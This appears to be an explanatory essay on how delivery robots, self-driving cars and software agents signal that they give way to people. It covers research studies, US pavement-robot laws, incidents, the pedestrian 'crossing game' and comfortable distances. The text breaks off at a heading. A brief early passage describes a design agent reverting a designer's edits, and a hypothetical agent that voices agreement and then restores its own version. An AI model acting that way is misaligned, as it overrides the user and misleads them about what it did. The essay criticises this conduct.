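# How AI agents should signal deference to humans in shared spaces

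## What it means for a machine to signal that it gives way

Delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents (AI systems that have no body and act through programs, files and web pages) increasingly work where people are walking, crossing a road or editing a document. A shared space is a physical or digital place where people and machines act at the same time and can get in each other's way. Deference means letting a person's movement, work or decision take precedence over the machine's own task. Letting people nearby know that a machine is deferring is a separate engineering problem from getting it to defer.

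When a nurse with a tray and a delivery robot meet at a hospital doorway wide enough for one, and the robot stops, the nurse sees only a stationary robot. It may have stopped to let the nurse through, because its software cannot work out where the nurse is heading, because the hospital has a rule that staff go before robots, or because something has broken. Real hospital robots do get stuck in ways that could cause this confusion. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* describes Moxi, a 300-pound robot that a hospital near Seattle brought in to carry supplies and medication. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse there, saw it get lost in corridors and move back and forth in front of the lifts, unable to tell which one to take. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes a simulated hospital where a robot that meets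 a person at a one-person doorway keeps backing off until the doorway is free. At least to someone who knows how the robot works, this behavior is giving way.

In the second encounter, a designer and a software agent are building the same web page on a shared canvas, and the designer takes hold of a button just as the agent starts to restyle it. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) put ten professional designers in roughly this position. Their first agent detected changes to the canvas but could not tell who had made them, so it sometimes misread or reverted a designer's edit. Designers who ran into this stopped intervening while the agent worked and saved their ideas about collaboration for the interview afterwards. They ended up deferring to the agent, although nobody had designed it that way. The second agent, CLEO, distinguished the designer's edits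 from its own and gave the designer's priority.

In both places, a machine may need to convey any of three messages. "You go first" means that the machine will hold back and the person can take the space or the button. "I am not sure" means that the machine has not settled on a next move, so the person should not count on one. "This is whose turn it is" tells the person who has priority, the right to go first under law, convention or an agreement. Priority stays the same whatever either party does, so a robot can let a nurse through when it has the right of way or barge ahead when it does not.

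A pause could mean any of the three, and confusing them can get someone hurt. A nurse who takes hesitation for an offer may step into the doorway just as the robot's planner finds a path. Adding words does not always help. The car display in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) showed a Japanese message meaning that the car was not moving. For liability reasons, its designers did not want the car to command pedestrians, so they avoided "You go first". The message was true and left the decision with the pedestrian, but the designers expected some people to think the car had broken down and needed help.

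### The act and the signal

Yielding is giving way in one encounter, and a signal is whatever lets the other party know about it. An implicit cue is information carried by the machine's ordinary behaviour, such as slowing down or moving aside. An explicit signal is added only to communicate, such as a light, text, a sound or a message.

Writers on traffic have used the terms "implicit communication" and "explicit communication" loosely. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) offers a workable test. It starts from the space-sharing conflict, a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. A behaviour that signals something to another road user is implicit communication if it also changes the signaller's own movement or perception, as braking does, and explicit if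 it changes neither, as with flashing the headlights.

They also interpret the "you go ahead" wave as both a request that the other person move and a commitment to go after them. A machine that waves someone through and then drives on without waiting has broken that commitment.

An implicit cue has some protection against this, since a robot that slows down has already done part of the yielding. A lamp costs nothing to switch on and binds the wheels to nothing. (Slowing can still mislead, of course: the robot may be slowing for a corner.)

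A machine's signal can fail to match its action in two ways. In the first, the machine yields and nobody can tell. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, had 12 people repeatedly cross paths with a wheeled robot at right angles. The robot's settings favoured the person in some trials and the robot in others, and in the trials that counted nobody told the participants which. Someone who understood what the robot was doing would be expected to walk in front of it when it was giving way and behind it when it was not.

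| Share of trials in which the person passed in front | Person has priority | Robot has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Plain collision avoidance | 33% | 55% |
| Motion planned to communicate | 72% | 50% |
| The same, plus a vibration signal on a wearable device | 94% | 11% |

With plain collision avoidance, people who had priority went first only a third of the time. Communicative motion helped a good deal. It had no clear effect when the robot was set to put its own progress first, and people still crossed in front of it half the time. Only the vibration (three short pulses for "person first", one long one for "robot first") let people distinguish the two situations reliably. I would not rely heavily on the exact figures, because there were only 12 participants. All of them had also learned the vibration code and practised with the robot beforehand, unlike a nurse who meets one at a doorway.

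The opposite failure is a false yield signal, where the machine signals that it will give way and then goes. The closest evidence here comes from people who misled others on purpose. Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions*, had two trained walkers head straight towards unsuspecting pedestrians in a university hallway while an observer recorded 220 encounters. A conflict meant a bump, a brush or a last-moment shift to one side. Conflicts occurred in 25% of encounters when the walkers looked where they were going, 28% when they looked down at a phone and gave no gaze cue, and 48% when they looked one way and walked the other. A wrong cue led to far more conflicts than a missing one, perhaps because, as the team suggests, people take more care around someone who is visibly not looking.

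A robot's motion can eventually correct a false signal. In a model by Che and colleagues, a robot signals "robot first" and then slows down to let the person pass. The person believes the signal at first, then changes their mind when they see the robot slow. This mistake causes a delay of a second or two. If the robot instead signals that it will give way and then keeps going, the person may already be in its path by the time its motion corrects the signal.

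### How people do it, and what a machine lacks

People settle most of these encounters without deliberately signalling. According to research reviewed in *Task-related gaze control in human crowd navigation*, walkers who change direction turn their eyes and head first, then the rest of the body. An earlier write-up of the hallway study, *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2020), lists other cues from the literature: shifting weight, placing a foot, and rotating the legs and pelvis. Strangers also adjust to one another while appearing not to. In the experiment behind *Waiting and walking with strangers*, people leaving a place together slowed down to avoid crowding others and turned only halfway towards them, still avoiding direct eye contact.

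It is less clear that the eyes themselves matter. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, had 45 pairs of people walk straight at each other and step aside at the last moment. Both walkers hesitated together in 8 to 9% of trials. This was more likely when their head directions differed little, a pattern that appeared only in the last half-second before someone stepped aside. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which operating a phone disrupted the coordination between walkers but wearing sunglasses did not. Together with the hallway result, this suggests that people mostly read where the head and body point, and that eye contact is secondary.

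When subtle cues fail and two people walking toward each other keep dodging to the same side, one of them usually stops and gestures for the other to go first. People also take turns in conversation and shared work, and colleagues at the same table can see from each other's hands what they are about to pick up.

A wheeled robot has no shoulders to turn before it changes direction. A self-driving car's sensors typically don't point at what they are detecting, as Markkula and colleagues note, so nothing in the car's ordinary behaviour corresponds to a driver's glance. That leaves movement, and people who cannot interpret it may hesitate or yield unnecessarily, as Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. Researchers who filmed delivery robots on public streets often saw people make way for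 them. The University of Nottingham's *New study finds invisible human work allows robots to deliver* mentions pedestrians moving aside and a window cleaner who paused his work to let a robot pass.

Designers can build substitutes for implicit cues. Hart and colleagues mounted a screen on their robot showing a head that turned towards the side the robot was about to take, and people understood it more readily than a flashing turn signal. By Markkula and colleagues' test, the head is an explicit signal even though it looks like an implicit cue, because turning it had no effect on what the robot could sense. It can be wrong as easily as a turn signal can. On a shared canvas, designers have to build every cue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual parts: a named cursor that shows where the agent is, visible marks on the agent's edits, and a notice when the agent and a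 person change the same region at once.

### Giving way without agreeing

A machine can defer to a person without agreeing that the person is right, and it can say plainly that they are making a mistake. Suppose a designer drags pale grey text onto a white background while an agent is working on that part of the page. An agent that defers leaves the text there, but it can still report that many readers will struggle to read it. A hospital robot can back out of a doorway for a nurse and continue to display that the sample it carries is overdue.

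An agent can also agree without yielding, as when it replies "good idea" to the designer's change and then restores its own version. This is worse for the designer than if the agent had objected but let the change stand.

Markkula and colleagues make a similar distinction for traffic. They separate behaviour that signals movement from behaviour that shows whether a road user appreciates what another has done, such as thanks, rude gestures and angry honking. For example, a driver can wait for another car and still honk at it. Applying this distinction to an agent's opinion of an edit goes beyond what they studied, but there is a practical reason to do so. If giving way had to include approval, the agent couldn't warn the person about the edit as they took charge.

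### Three tests

Whether a signal of deference works comes down to three questions, and a design can pass one and fail another.

It is easy to ask people whether they understood a signal, but it is better to watch what they do. Hart and colleagues had their robot always move to its left, against the local habit of keeping right, and start its turn too late for anyone to react to the movement itself. A participant who got out of the way in time had almost certainly understood the signal.

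Signalling can also affect how people move. In Che and colleagues' experiment, people with priority walked 6.42 metres on average when the robot used both motion and vibration, against 6.79 with plain collision avoidance. Goyal and colleagues found that legible motion, which lets an observer infer the robot's intention early and correctly, kept distracted pedestrians moving smoothly, though their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this. Even a truthful signal can lead someone into danger. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which pedestrians crossed a road with several lanes. A yielding message on a vehicle in one lane could mislead them about the vehicle in the next.

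People who encounter a machine cannot know in advance whether it will do what it signalled, and their confidence is a poor guide. Che and colleagues' participants rated their trust in the robot at 6.58 out of 7 when it used the vibrations and 3.33 when it only avoided collisions. That trust had some basis, because the vibrations reported the planner's real intention. But a robot with the same vibrations and a less dependable planner could well get the same rating on the first day. Relying on a machine or its signal more than its reliability warrants is overtrust, and detecting it requires comparing what the machine signalled with what it then did.

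## Who goes first, and whether machines should always give way

A robot's signal that a person may go first means little without a rule about who should, so designers have to choose that rule before they choose a light or a movement to express it. In many places the law provides one. People also go by order of arrival, urgency, vulnerability and local custom, which often conflict.

The simplest rule is order of arrival, where whoever reaches the doorway first goes through first. Nobody has to judge anybody's needs, but the rule puts slow people at a disadvantage, because a robot moving at walking pace will reach most doorways before a man with a walking frame. A rule based on vulnerability would let the man through first, because he would be hurt more in a collision and cannot easily step aside. The robot's software would have to recognise his limited mobility to apply this rule.

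Bystanders often cannot see what makes a task urgent. A nurse doesn't know whether the robot in the corridor is carrying a blood sample or clean towels. An emergency crew's urgency is obvious, yet machines still get in the way. Driverless taxis made headlines in 2026 for impeding first responders, as Trevellyan notes in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). Futurism reported that delivery robots in Hollywood drove up to a group of police, firefighters and paramedics at work and stopped beside them. One backed out after about half a minute, while another stayed less than a foot away. The robots appeared to belong to the pavement delivery company Serve Robotics. Stopping near people is normally cautious, but here it left the robots in space the crew might need.

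Customs vary from place to place. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Fortune*, drawing on a company executive's presentation, that Serve's robots encounter unfamiliar customs when they move from the West Coast to the East Coast. Pedestrians may also assume they have priority where the road has no markings, as they did in CityMobil2, a European trial of driverless shuttles that Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues (2022) describe in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*.

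### What the law requires of pavement robots

Several American states have settled the question in the pedestrian's favour. Their statutes call the robots "personal delivery devices", and the key clauses are short:

- **Florida.** Under *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* in the Florida Statutes (2025), a device "must yield the right-of-way to pedestrians on the sidewalk or crosswalk". It must also not unreasonably interfere with them.
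- **Louisiana.** The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 606* (2026) lets a business operate a device provided that it "yields to or does not obstruct the right-of-way" of all other lawful traffic, pedestrians included. The legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026) gives 29 May 2026 as the date it took effect.
- **Texas.** The Texas Legislature requires a device to "yield the right-of-way to all other traffic, including pedestrians", and not to obstruct that traffic unreasonably.

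The Florida clause is an exception to the state's general rule, which gives a device all the rights and duties of a pedestrian. Without the exception, a robot and a person on the same pavement would have the same rights. Louisiana also starts by giving devices the rights of a pedestrian or cyclist, and the "or" in its yielding clause gives an operator some room to argue that keeping out of the way is enough.

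Elsewhere the law puts the duty on a person. Under the Iowa Code (2024), the operator must ensure that the device does not obstruct anyone's right of way, and a violation is a simple misdemeanour. *Avoiding Collisions; Yielding the Right of Way; Warning of Approach*, in the Georgia Code (2022), requires operators to yield to pedestrians and the device to make a sound when it comes within six feet of one. But that sound could mean "I have seen you, go ahead" or "watch out, I'm coming through", and only the first fits the duty to yield.

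None of these clauses defines what movement counts as yielding. A robot that stops in the middle of a narrow pavement has arguably yielded, but it is still in the way.

Cities have tried to fill in the details, within limits that states set. Florida cities cannot ban the robots or cap their number. Under Louisiana's 2026 act, local governments can regulate the robots but no longer prohibit them. According to the Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables*, commissioners in that city, near Miami, voted unanimously that robots must always yield to pedestrians, not exceed 7 mph on pavements and not loiter for more than 30 minutes unless they are collecting or delivering food. They gave Serve, which operates the robots there, six months to comply.

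Chicago relies on permits for sidewalk robots. Its pilot programme needs a council vote to continue past May 2027, and until then aldermen can hold up deployments in their own wards, as one has in the 1st Ward, according to *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (Hoodline, 2026). In California, Culver City approved a one-year pilot in August 2026, according to *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (Culver City Crossroads, 2026), while Glendale paused deliveries. Restaurant Business reported that a Glendale council member had recently seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp.

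Some countries have no specific rule for delivery robots. Living Streets, a British walking charity, complains in *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026) that robots run in Sheffield, Leeds, Bristol and other cities without any explicit law governing them. Sweden treats them as motorised equipment, a class that also covers lawn mowers and motorbikes. Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* that if Stockholm used that class to keep robots off its narrowest pavements, it would also ban motorbikes from the same streets.

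### What happens on the pavement

The Coral Gables rules came out of a disagreement about whether the robots yield. Vice Mayor Rhonda Anderson told the commission that the robots do not move aside for pedestrians, including disabled people, and that they occupy the middle of even the wider pavements. Commissioner Ariel Fernandez had seen them stop to let him and other pedestrians cross first.

Yariel Diaz, Serve's director of accessibility, said the robots often keep to the middle of the sidewalk because it is the safest place to avoid car doors that open and people who jump in from the street. Diaz added that a robot that cannot move out of the way quickly will stop, and a remote supervisor then decides what it does next.

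All three could be right, because the same stop can give way to one person and obstruct another. Someone on foot can walk around a stopped robot and may well take the stop as a courtesy. Someone in a wheelchair may have to reverse along the pavement to get past, which Anderson called a barrier to access and a violation of federal disability law.

The collision in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025 was worse, because the robot kept moving into the person's path. Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter when he met a Serve robot. By his account in ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), the robot kept blocking him, cut him off when he got past, stopped so that his scooter hit it, and then backed into him. He said the movement looked intentional (The Star, *A delivery robot collided with a disabled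 man on LA street*, 2025). His phone video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, along with death threats and accusations that he had staged the crash.

Serve Robotics accepted that its robot had blocked a man in a mobility scooter. It said its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed a pedestrian nearby and came to a full stop, which the company calls its fail-safe state. Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025) quotes the company as saying the robot stopped "after attempting to cede the right of way".

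If Serve's explanation is correct, the robot was trying to give way and every attempt made things worse. A robot that yields by moving aside has to predict where the other party is going. After a few wrong predictions in a row, it seems to be blocking the person on purpose. The robot's full stop came too late because Chaney was already accelerating to get around it. Stopping early at the edge of the pavement would probably have served him better than trying to predict his path.

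In the Chicago case of September 2026, several robots belonging to Coco, another delivery company, blocked a pavement, but there was no collision. Becca Ostien filmed them while out on a run and captioned the video "run route was crowded this morning", ABC7 Chicago reported in *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). CBS News placed the scene in Lincoln Park and described residents' frustration about pavement traffic jams in *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026).

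Coco blamed a deployment error, saying that several robots had rerouted at the same moment as they left their station for the day and formed what it called a temporary cluster. The company said staff cleared the robots within minutes and that it had since fixed the routing behaviour and added safeguards. Outside reports do not confirm the cause of the blockage or how long it lasted.

Yielding rules are written for one robot meeting one person. When several robots stop close together to let people past, they can leave no gap between them. The software that dispatches the fleet should prevent this, because no single robot can make room by stopping.

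*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Starship Technologies robot in Tallinn failed to yield to a bus when it entered a junction on a "no walk" signal during rush hour. The driver braked hard, and at least nine passengers were hurt. The robot hit the front of the bus and reportedly carried on with its delivery. Starship's head of operations blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights, which had apparently confused the robot's sensors. No signal from the robot could have helped the injured passengers, because they were inside the bus.

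Wilkins also mentions an Arizona lawsuit in which a 73-year-old woman alleges that a Starship robot knocked her down and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up.

It is hard to tell how common such failures are. Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in a year when their robots covered nearly 30,000 miles of pavement, according to Government Technology. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge told Next City that complaints about brusque treatment were "pretty infrequent" (*Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, 2026).

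These figures count what people report, and CBS News notes that Chicago's permits require companies to report injuries. The figures leave out people who step aside without reporting it. John Roberts, a Chicago resident quoted by MyJoyOnline, was walking with his family when they had to dodge a robot on what he called "the one strip reserved for walking". Nobody was hurt, so an injury log would not include the incident, even though the robot was supposed to give way to the family.

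### The crossing game

So far the complaint has been that machines yield too little. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, raised the opposite worry, that a machine that always yields may give people a reason to take advantage of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side would rather the other gave way but both do badly if neither does.

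The pedestrian's side of the game fits in one inequality. Let p be the probability that the vehicle yields, b the pedestrian's gain from crossing now, and L the loss if the vehicle hits them. Waiting counts as zero. Stepping out brings b with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, so it pays when

p × b − (1 − p) × L > 0, or equivalently p > L / (b + L).

If a pedestrian gains 1 when the driver stops and loses 1,000 when the driver doesn't, stepping out is worthwhile only if the probability of stopping, p, is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. With a driver who stops 99 times in 100, the pedestrian's expected result is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so the sensible choice is to wait. If pedestrians know that a car will always stop, p is 1, and stepping out in front of it is worthwhile however small the gain.

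Fear of a crash keeps pedestrians at the kerb, and a perfectly cautious car removes that fear. "The pedestrian knows that the autonomous vehicle will not be drunk or distracted," Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*. In a blog post about the article, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagined gridlock in Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix in 2050.

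The argument depends on pedestrians knowing which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that Millard-Ball's article also makes this point, since self-driving cars will arrive gradually among human-driven ones. Suppose, in the inequality, that human drivers stop nine times in ten and self-driving cars always do. If pedestrians cannot tell them apart, self-driving cars have to make up about 99% of traffic before p passes 0.999. A special lamp or distinctive roof sensor would remove the protection that self-driving cars get from looking like the others, because people could then pick out the cars that are sure to stop.

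The threshold is also lower on a pavement, because a delivery robot moving at walking pace does far less damage than a car. If L is 10 instead of 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.91, and people can reasonably step in front of a robot that fails to stop one time in twenty. Small robots already have little power to hold people back, so they lose much less than cars would from a promise always to yield.

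Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, test a remedy for the "Freezing Robot Problem", in which pedestrians learn to assert priority at every meeting and the vehicle stops making progress. Their vehicle does not always yield. It maintains a very small risk of collision, or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close, and weighs these against the time it loses by waiting.

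They tried this with a real vehicle and human participants. A model called Sequential Chicken, in which both sides repeatedly choose whether to keep going or slow down, fitted the pedestrians' behaviour well, but the fitted penalty for a collision was low. Soni and Fox suggest that people were planning to avoid an invasion of their personal space as well as a crash. The experiment's safety limits may partly explain the low penalty, since participants had good reason to think nobody would let the vehicle run them over.

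If discomfort is enough to make people take turns, a vehicle would not need to threaten injury. But on a Florida pavement, even causing discomfort seems hard to reconcile with a duty to yield. It would also be hardest on people who cannot get out of the way quickly.

### Do people take advantage?

The best count of ordinary behaviour comes from Wang and colleagues, who reviewed video of 52 drives in Sydney by a small electric vehicle through two shared pedestrian areas and a car park on and near a university campus. A person drove the vehicle at about 7.6 km/h and stopped only when pedestrians blocked the way. In 304 encounters, people changed their path for it 108 times, people standing nearby made way 40 times, and people stopped to let it pass 22 times. In 25 encounters, someone warned a companion that it was coming. Most people who had to choose whether to give way did so, even in places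 designed to favour pedestrians.

This doesn't refute Millard-Ball, because a human driver sat in the vehicle and nobody had reason to think that it would always stop. Vehicles without a visible driver are a closer test, and Wang and colleagues collect mixed findings on them from earlier field studies. Some pedestrians tested or photographed the vehicles. In one study people kept away from the vehicle, and in another some deliberately blocked its path or shouted abuse at it.

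The best-known case of persistent obstruction comes from Brščić and colleagues' *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015). Children in a Japanese shopping mall repeatedly stood in a working robot's way, and some insulted, kicked or punched it. The team built a statistical model of when abuse was likely and had the robot move away beforehand, which reduced the abuse.

Adults do it too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a pedestrian in Philadelphia sat on an Uber Eats robot during a delivery in March 2026, and that within two weeks someone kicked another one over around midnight.

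These cases show that people do obstruct machines, but they fit the crossing game poorly. The pedestrian in that game wants to cross the road and steps out because it is safe. The children in the mall weren't trying to get anywhere, and whoever kicked over the Philadelphia robot saved no time by doing so. One could keep the inequality by counting the fun as part of b, but then the remedy changes. It would be indefensible for a robot to push through a group of children to discourage them, whereas the mall robot got away by leaving early, which threatened nobody.

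Exploitation of the kind Millard-Ball describes may be rare. In *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (Business Insider, 2026), chief executives of delivery robot companies say that most people ignore their robots and some help them. They have an obvious interest in saying so, though the Sydney videos support their account. A more serious problem is that Millard-Ball predicts what people will do once they have learned that a vehicle always stops. Brief encounters with an unfamiliar machine are weak evidence about habits that might take years to form.

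### The price of waiting, and when a machine may ask to go first

Even if people do take advantage, the delay may be worth accepting. A delivery robot that stops for five seconds forty times in one trip arrives a little over three minutes late. Serve already accepts such delays. Diaz told the Miami Herald that its robots will wait two or three light cycles at a crossing so that pedestrians can go first.

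Giving way causes more delay on a road, because a car stuck waiting also holds up the bus behind it. A city can limit this delay without making the car more aggressive by installing traffic signals at crossings. The signals give pedestrians and vehicles separate turns, so neither has to force the other to yield.

Some errands are urgent enough that the machine arguably should go first. A hospital could decide that a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre has priority over staff on their way to lunch. Staff would have to know the rule, and the robot would have to show when it applies, since an urgent trip looks like any other from the outside. In Che and colleagues' experiment, a clear "robot first" signal got most people to pass behind the robot.

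Delivery robots in Seoul already ask pedestrians to move. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) walked alongside the robots through crowded streets and heard them sound a car horn or play a polite recording of the title's words. The request was easy to understand and people cleared the path, but the errand was an ordinary delivery. The robots had shifted a general duty to make room onto everyone else.

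An operator benefits whenever people let its robot pass, and playing the request takes almost no effort, so operators will be tempted to use it on every trip. After enough false alarms, staff would have good reason to ignore a robot that really is carrying blood. Someone other than the operator should therefore decide which errands qualify for priority. A robot that asks to pass must also be ready to make room itself, because a deaf pedestrian may not hear the request and a wheelchair user may have nowhere to go.

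## Distance and speed around people

A duty to yield doesn't specify how much room a robot should give a person or how fast it may move near them. A robot can pass a nurse without touching her and still make her flinch or press herself against the wall. Designers can start with proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from others and what those distances convey.

### Zones from human encounters

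More than half a century ago, the American anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into four zones, based on how North Americans behaved. *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a version in which lovers and close friends come within 0.45 metres, friends talk at 0.45 to 1.2 metres, people who are not friends talk at 1.2 to 3.6 metres, and public speaking takes place at greater distances. People choose these distances without thinking, following norms absorbed from their society, according to *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot*, and the norms differ considerably between cultures.

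Hall's middle zones describe people who have stopped to talk, so they are a poor basis for programming a robot to keep 1.2 metres from strangers it passes. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that walkers who pass each other aim for about 80 centimetres. In a corridor 2.2 metres wide, a robot that kept to the 1.2-metre rule could get past someone only if both stayed close to opposite walls.

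People also don't treat robots consistently as people or as objects. *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which preferred distances ranged from 30 to 173 centimetres. Most participants in *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020) stood around half a metre from a small robot, near the inner edge of the human personal zone. If they had shrunk the zone in proportion to the robot, they would have stood 16 to 42 centimetres away.

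Joosse and colleagues had either a robot or a trained assistant approach and stand too close to each of 85 people while they searched a "Where's Waldo" poster. Coders rated videos of the encounters for surprise, restlessness, steps away and similar reactions. The total averaged 11.3 for the assistant and 9.7 for the robot, but people moved away from both about equally.

Participants may have forgiven the robot because they didn't expect it to be polite. They could also have heard it coming, since its motors made the only noise in an empty room, while the assistants wore soft shoes. The experiment was too small to be conclusive, since the team calculated that it needed 136 participants. If people step back as far from a robot as from a person, their calmer expressions are a poor reason to let it come closer.

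### Letting people stop the robot

Many researchers measure comfortable distance with the stop-distance method. The robot drives slowly towards a participant, who stops it when it gets uncomfortably close, and the experimenter measures the remaining gap. Oechsner and colleagues trace the method to Williams, who used it to study the space between people.

The distance people keep depends on who is moving. In the virtual-reality experiment reported in *Body Space in Social Interactions*, participants kept an average of 33 centimetres away when they approached a virtual figure and 61 centimetres when it approached them. A designer who relies on how close people walk to a parked robot will therefore underestimate how much room they want when it drives up to them.

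Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Data for: How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, describe the data behind their meta-analysis of this literature. They had to obtain some of it by e-mail or estimate it from the figures and text of the original articles. A pooled distance based partly on such estimates cannot be trusted to the centimetre. Averaging also hides why one experiment produced a distance of 30 centimetres and another 173, which is what a designer most needs to know.

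One likely reason is the robot's arm posture. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk straight towards each of 41 seated people at 0.4 metres per second, holding its arms in one of four postures. Participants clicked a mouse to stop it, and each did this in a room 2.5 metres wide and in another 5 metres wide.

| Arm posture | Forward reach | Average stopping distance, narrow room | Average stopping distance, wide room | Distance acceptable to 80% |
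|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| Partly extended | 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| Fully extended | 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

People stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres farther away when its arms were fully extended. Gao and colleagues measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so part of this increase is the length of the arms, and the figure may overstate how strongly people reacted to them. The arms reached 45 centimetres forward, which left the nearest part of the robot 9 to 14 centimetres closer to people than when its arms hung down. People may have judged the distance by the robot's body, or by some mixture of its body and hands, but the experiment cannot show which.

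The last column is more useful to a designer because an average stopping distance is too close for roughly half the people, while only one person in five would have stopped the robot before it reached the 80% boundary. A robot that needs to come within 1.10 metres of someone should halt at 1.47 metres if its arms are out. If it lowers them there, it can continue to 1.10 metres, where Gao and colleagues predict that about 8% of people would stop it, compared with 36% if it kept its arms out. They calculated this from the stopping distances, and nobody has yet tested lowering the arms partway through an approach.

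What a robot carries also affects how fast and how close people want it to come. Oechsner and colleagues let 48 people set the speed and stopping distance of a robot arm that handed them kitchen objects, from a sponge to a chef's knife. Both settings varied with how dangerous people consider the object. A hospital might therefore need different distances for robots carrying towels and robots carrying scissors.

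Stopping distances can miss discomfort, though, because a person can be uneasy for some time before they press the button to stop a robot. In Gao and colleagues' narrow room, 36 of the 41 participants felt more constrained by the robot, and their pupils were wider, a sign of arousal or mental effort. Yet they did not stop the robot detectably earlier. *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work* (Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues, 2022) reports something similar with 72 people and a manufacturing robot. Neither the size of the room nor a distracting mental task had a direct effect on comfortable distance, but both made people feel more tense and less in control, and people who felt that way kept the robot further away.

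The button also introduces a delay. Gao and colleagues recorded the distance only after the robot had stopped. At 0.4 metres per second, a robot travels 20 centimetres in the half-second it might take for someone to click and the motors to respond.

### Speed and the time left

Most people who meet a robot in a corridor are walking and have no button to stop it. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk towards a wheeled robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. Half met it five times at 1.4 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and half met it five times at 2.8 metres per second. Two recordings failed, and in the remaining 158 trials comfort averaged 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one.

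For comparison, the 7 mph limit that Coral Gables chose for its pavements is about 3.1 metres per second, which is faster than either.

Comfort rose sharply as the closest distance passed about 0.5 metres, then levelled off. The strongest single correlate of comfort was the projected time to collision, which is the time left before impact if both parties keep their present speed and direction. This measure combines distance and speed. If a person walking at 1.3 metres per second is 3 metres from a robot and they are heading straight towards each other, the time to collision is 1.1 seconds when the robot moves at 1.4 metres per second and 0.7 seconds when it moves at 2.8.

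On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, time to collision scored 0.269, only slightly higher than closest distance at 0.219 and speed at 0.214. Jafari and colleagues also combined six measurements to predict whether a person was comfortable, but this predictor is not ready to control a robot. It was right in 96 of 145 trials, while guessing "comfortable" every time would have been right in 95. They also tested it on the same trials they had used to build it.

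A hidden operator drove the robot by remote control while participants believed it was autonomous, so it may have swerved differently from a robot that plans its own path.

Neggers and colleagues tested a wider range of speeds, from 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second, with 21 usable participants. Higher speeds were generally less comfortable, but the slowest robot did not do best overall. People preferred the slowest robot when it passed at 60 centimetres, but at more than 80 centimetres they were more comfortable with one moving at 0.8 metres per second. The team suggests this was because participants often had to stand around until the slow robot finished its run. A robot that cautiously creeps past everyone in a busy corridor can be a nuisance for the same reason.

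The direction of approach also matters. People rated a robot that came towards them and passed at 5.51 out of 7, and one that overtook them from behind at 4.55. In an earlier experiment from the same Eindhoven group, *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (2021), robots drove past people who were standing still. People were least comfortable when the robot passed behind them, which suggests that personal space is not circular. With a humanoid robot, comfort averaged 5.47 in front and 4.19 behind. The difference was smaller with a boxy industrial robot.

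Some participants could hear the robot behind them and feel the floor vibrate, but they could not see where it was going. This may also be why people in *The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots* found a following robot more comfortable and trustworthy when it stayed farther back, in Hall's social zone, than when it was in the personal zone.

### Distance as a cost in the robot's planner

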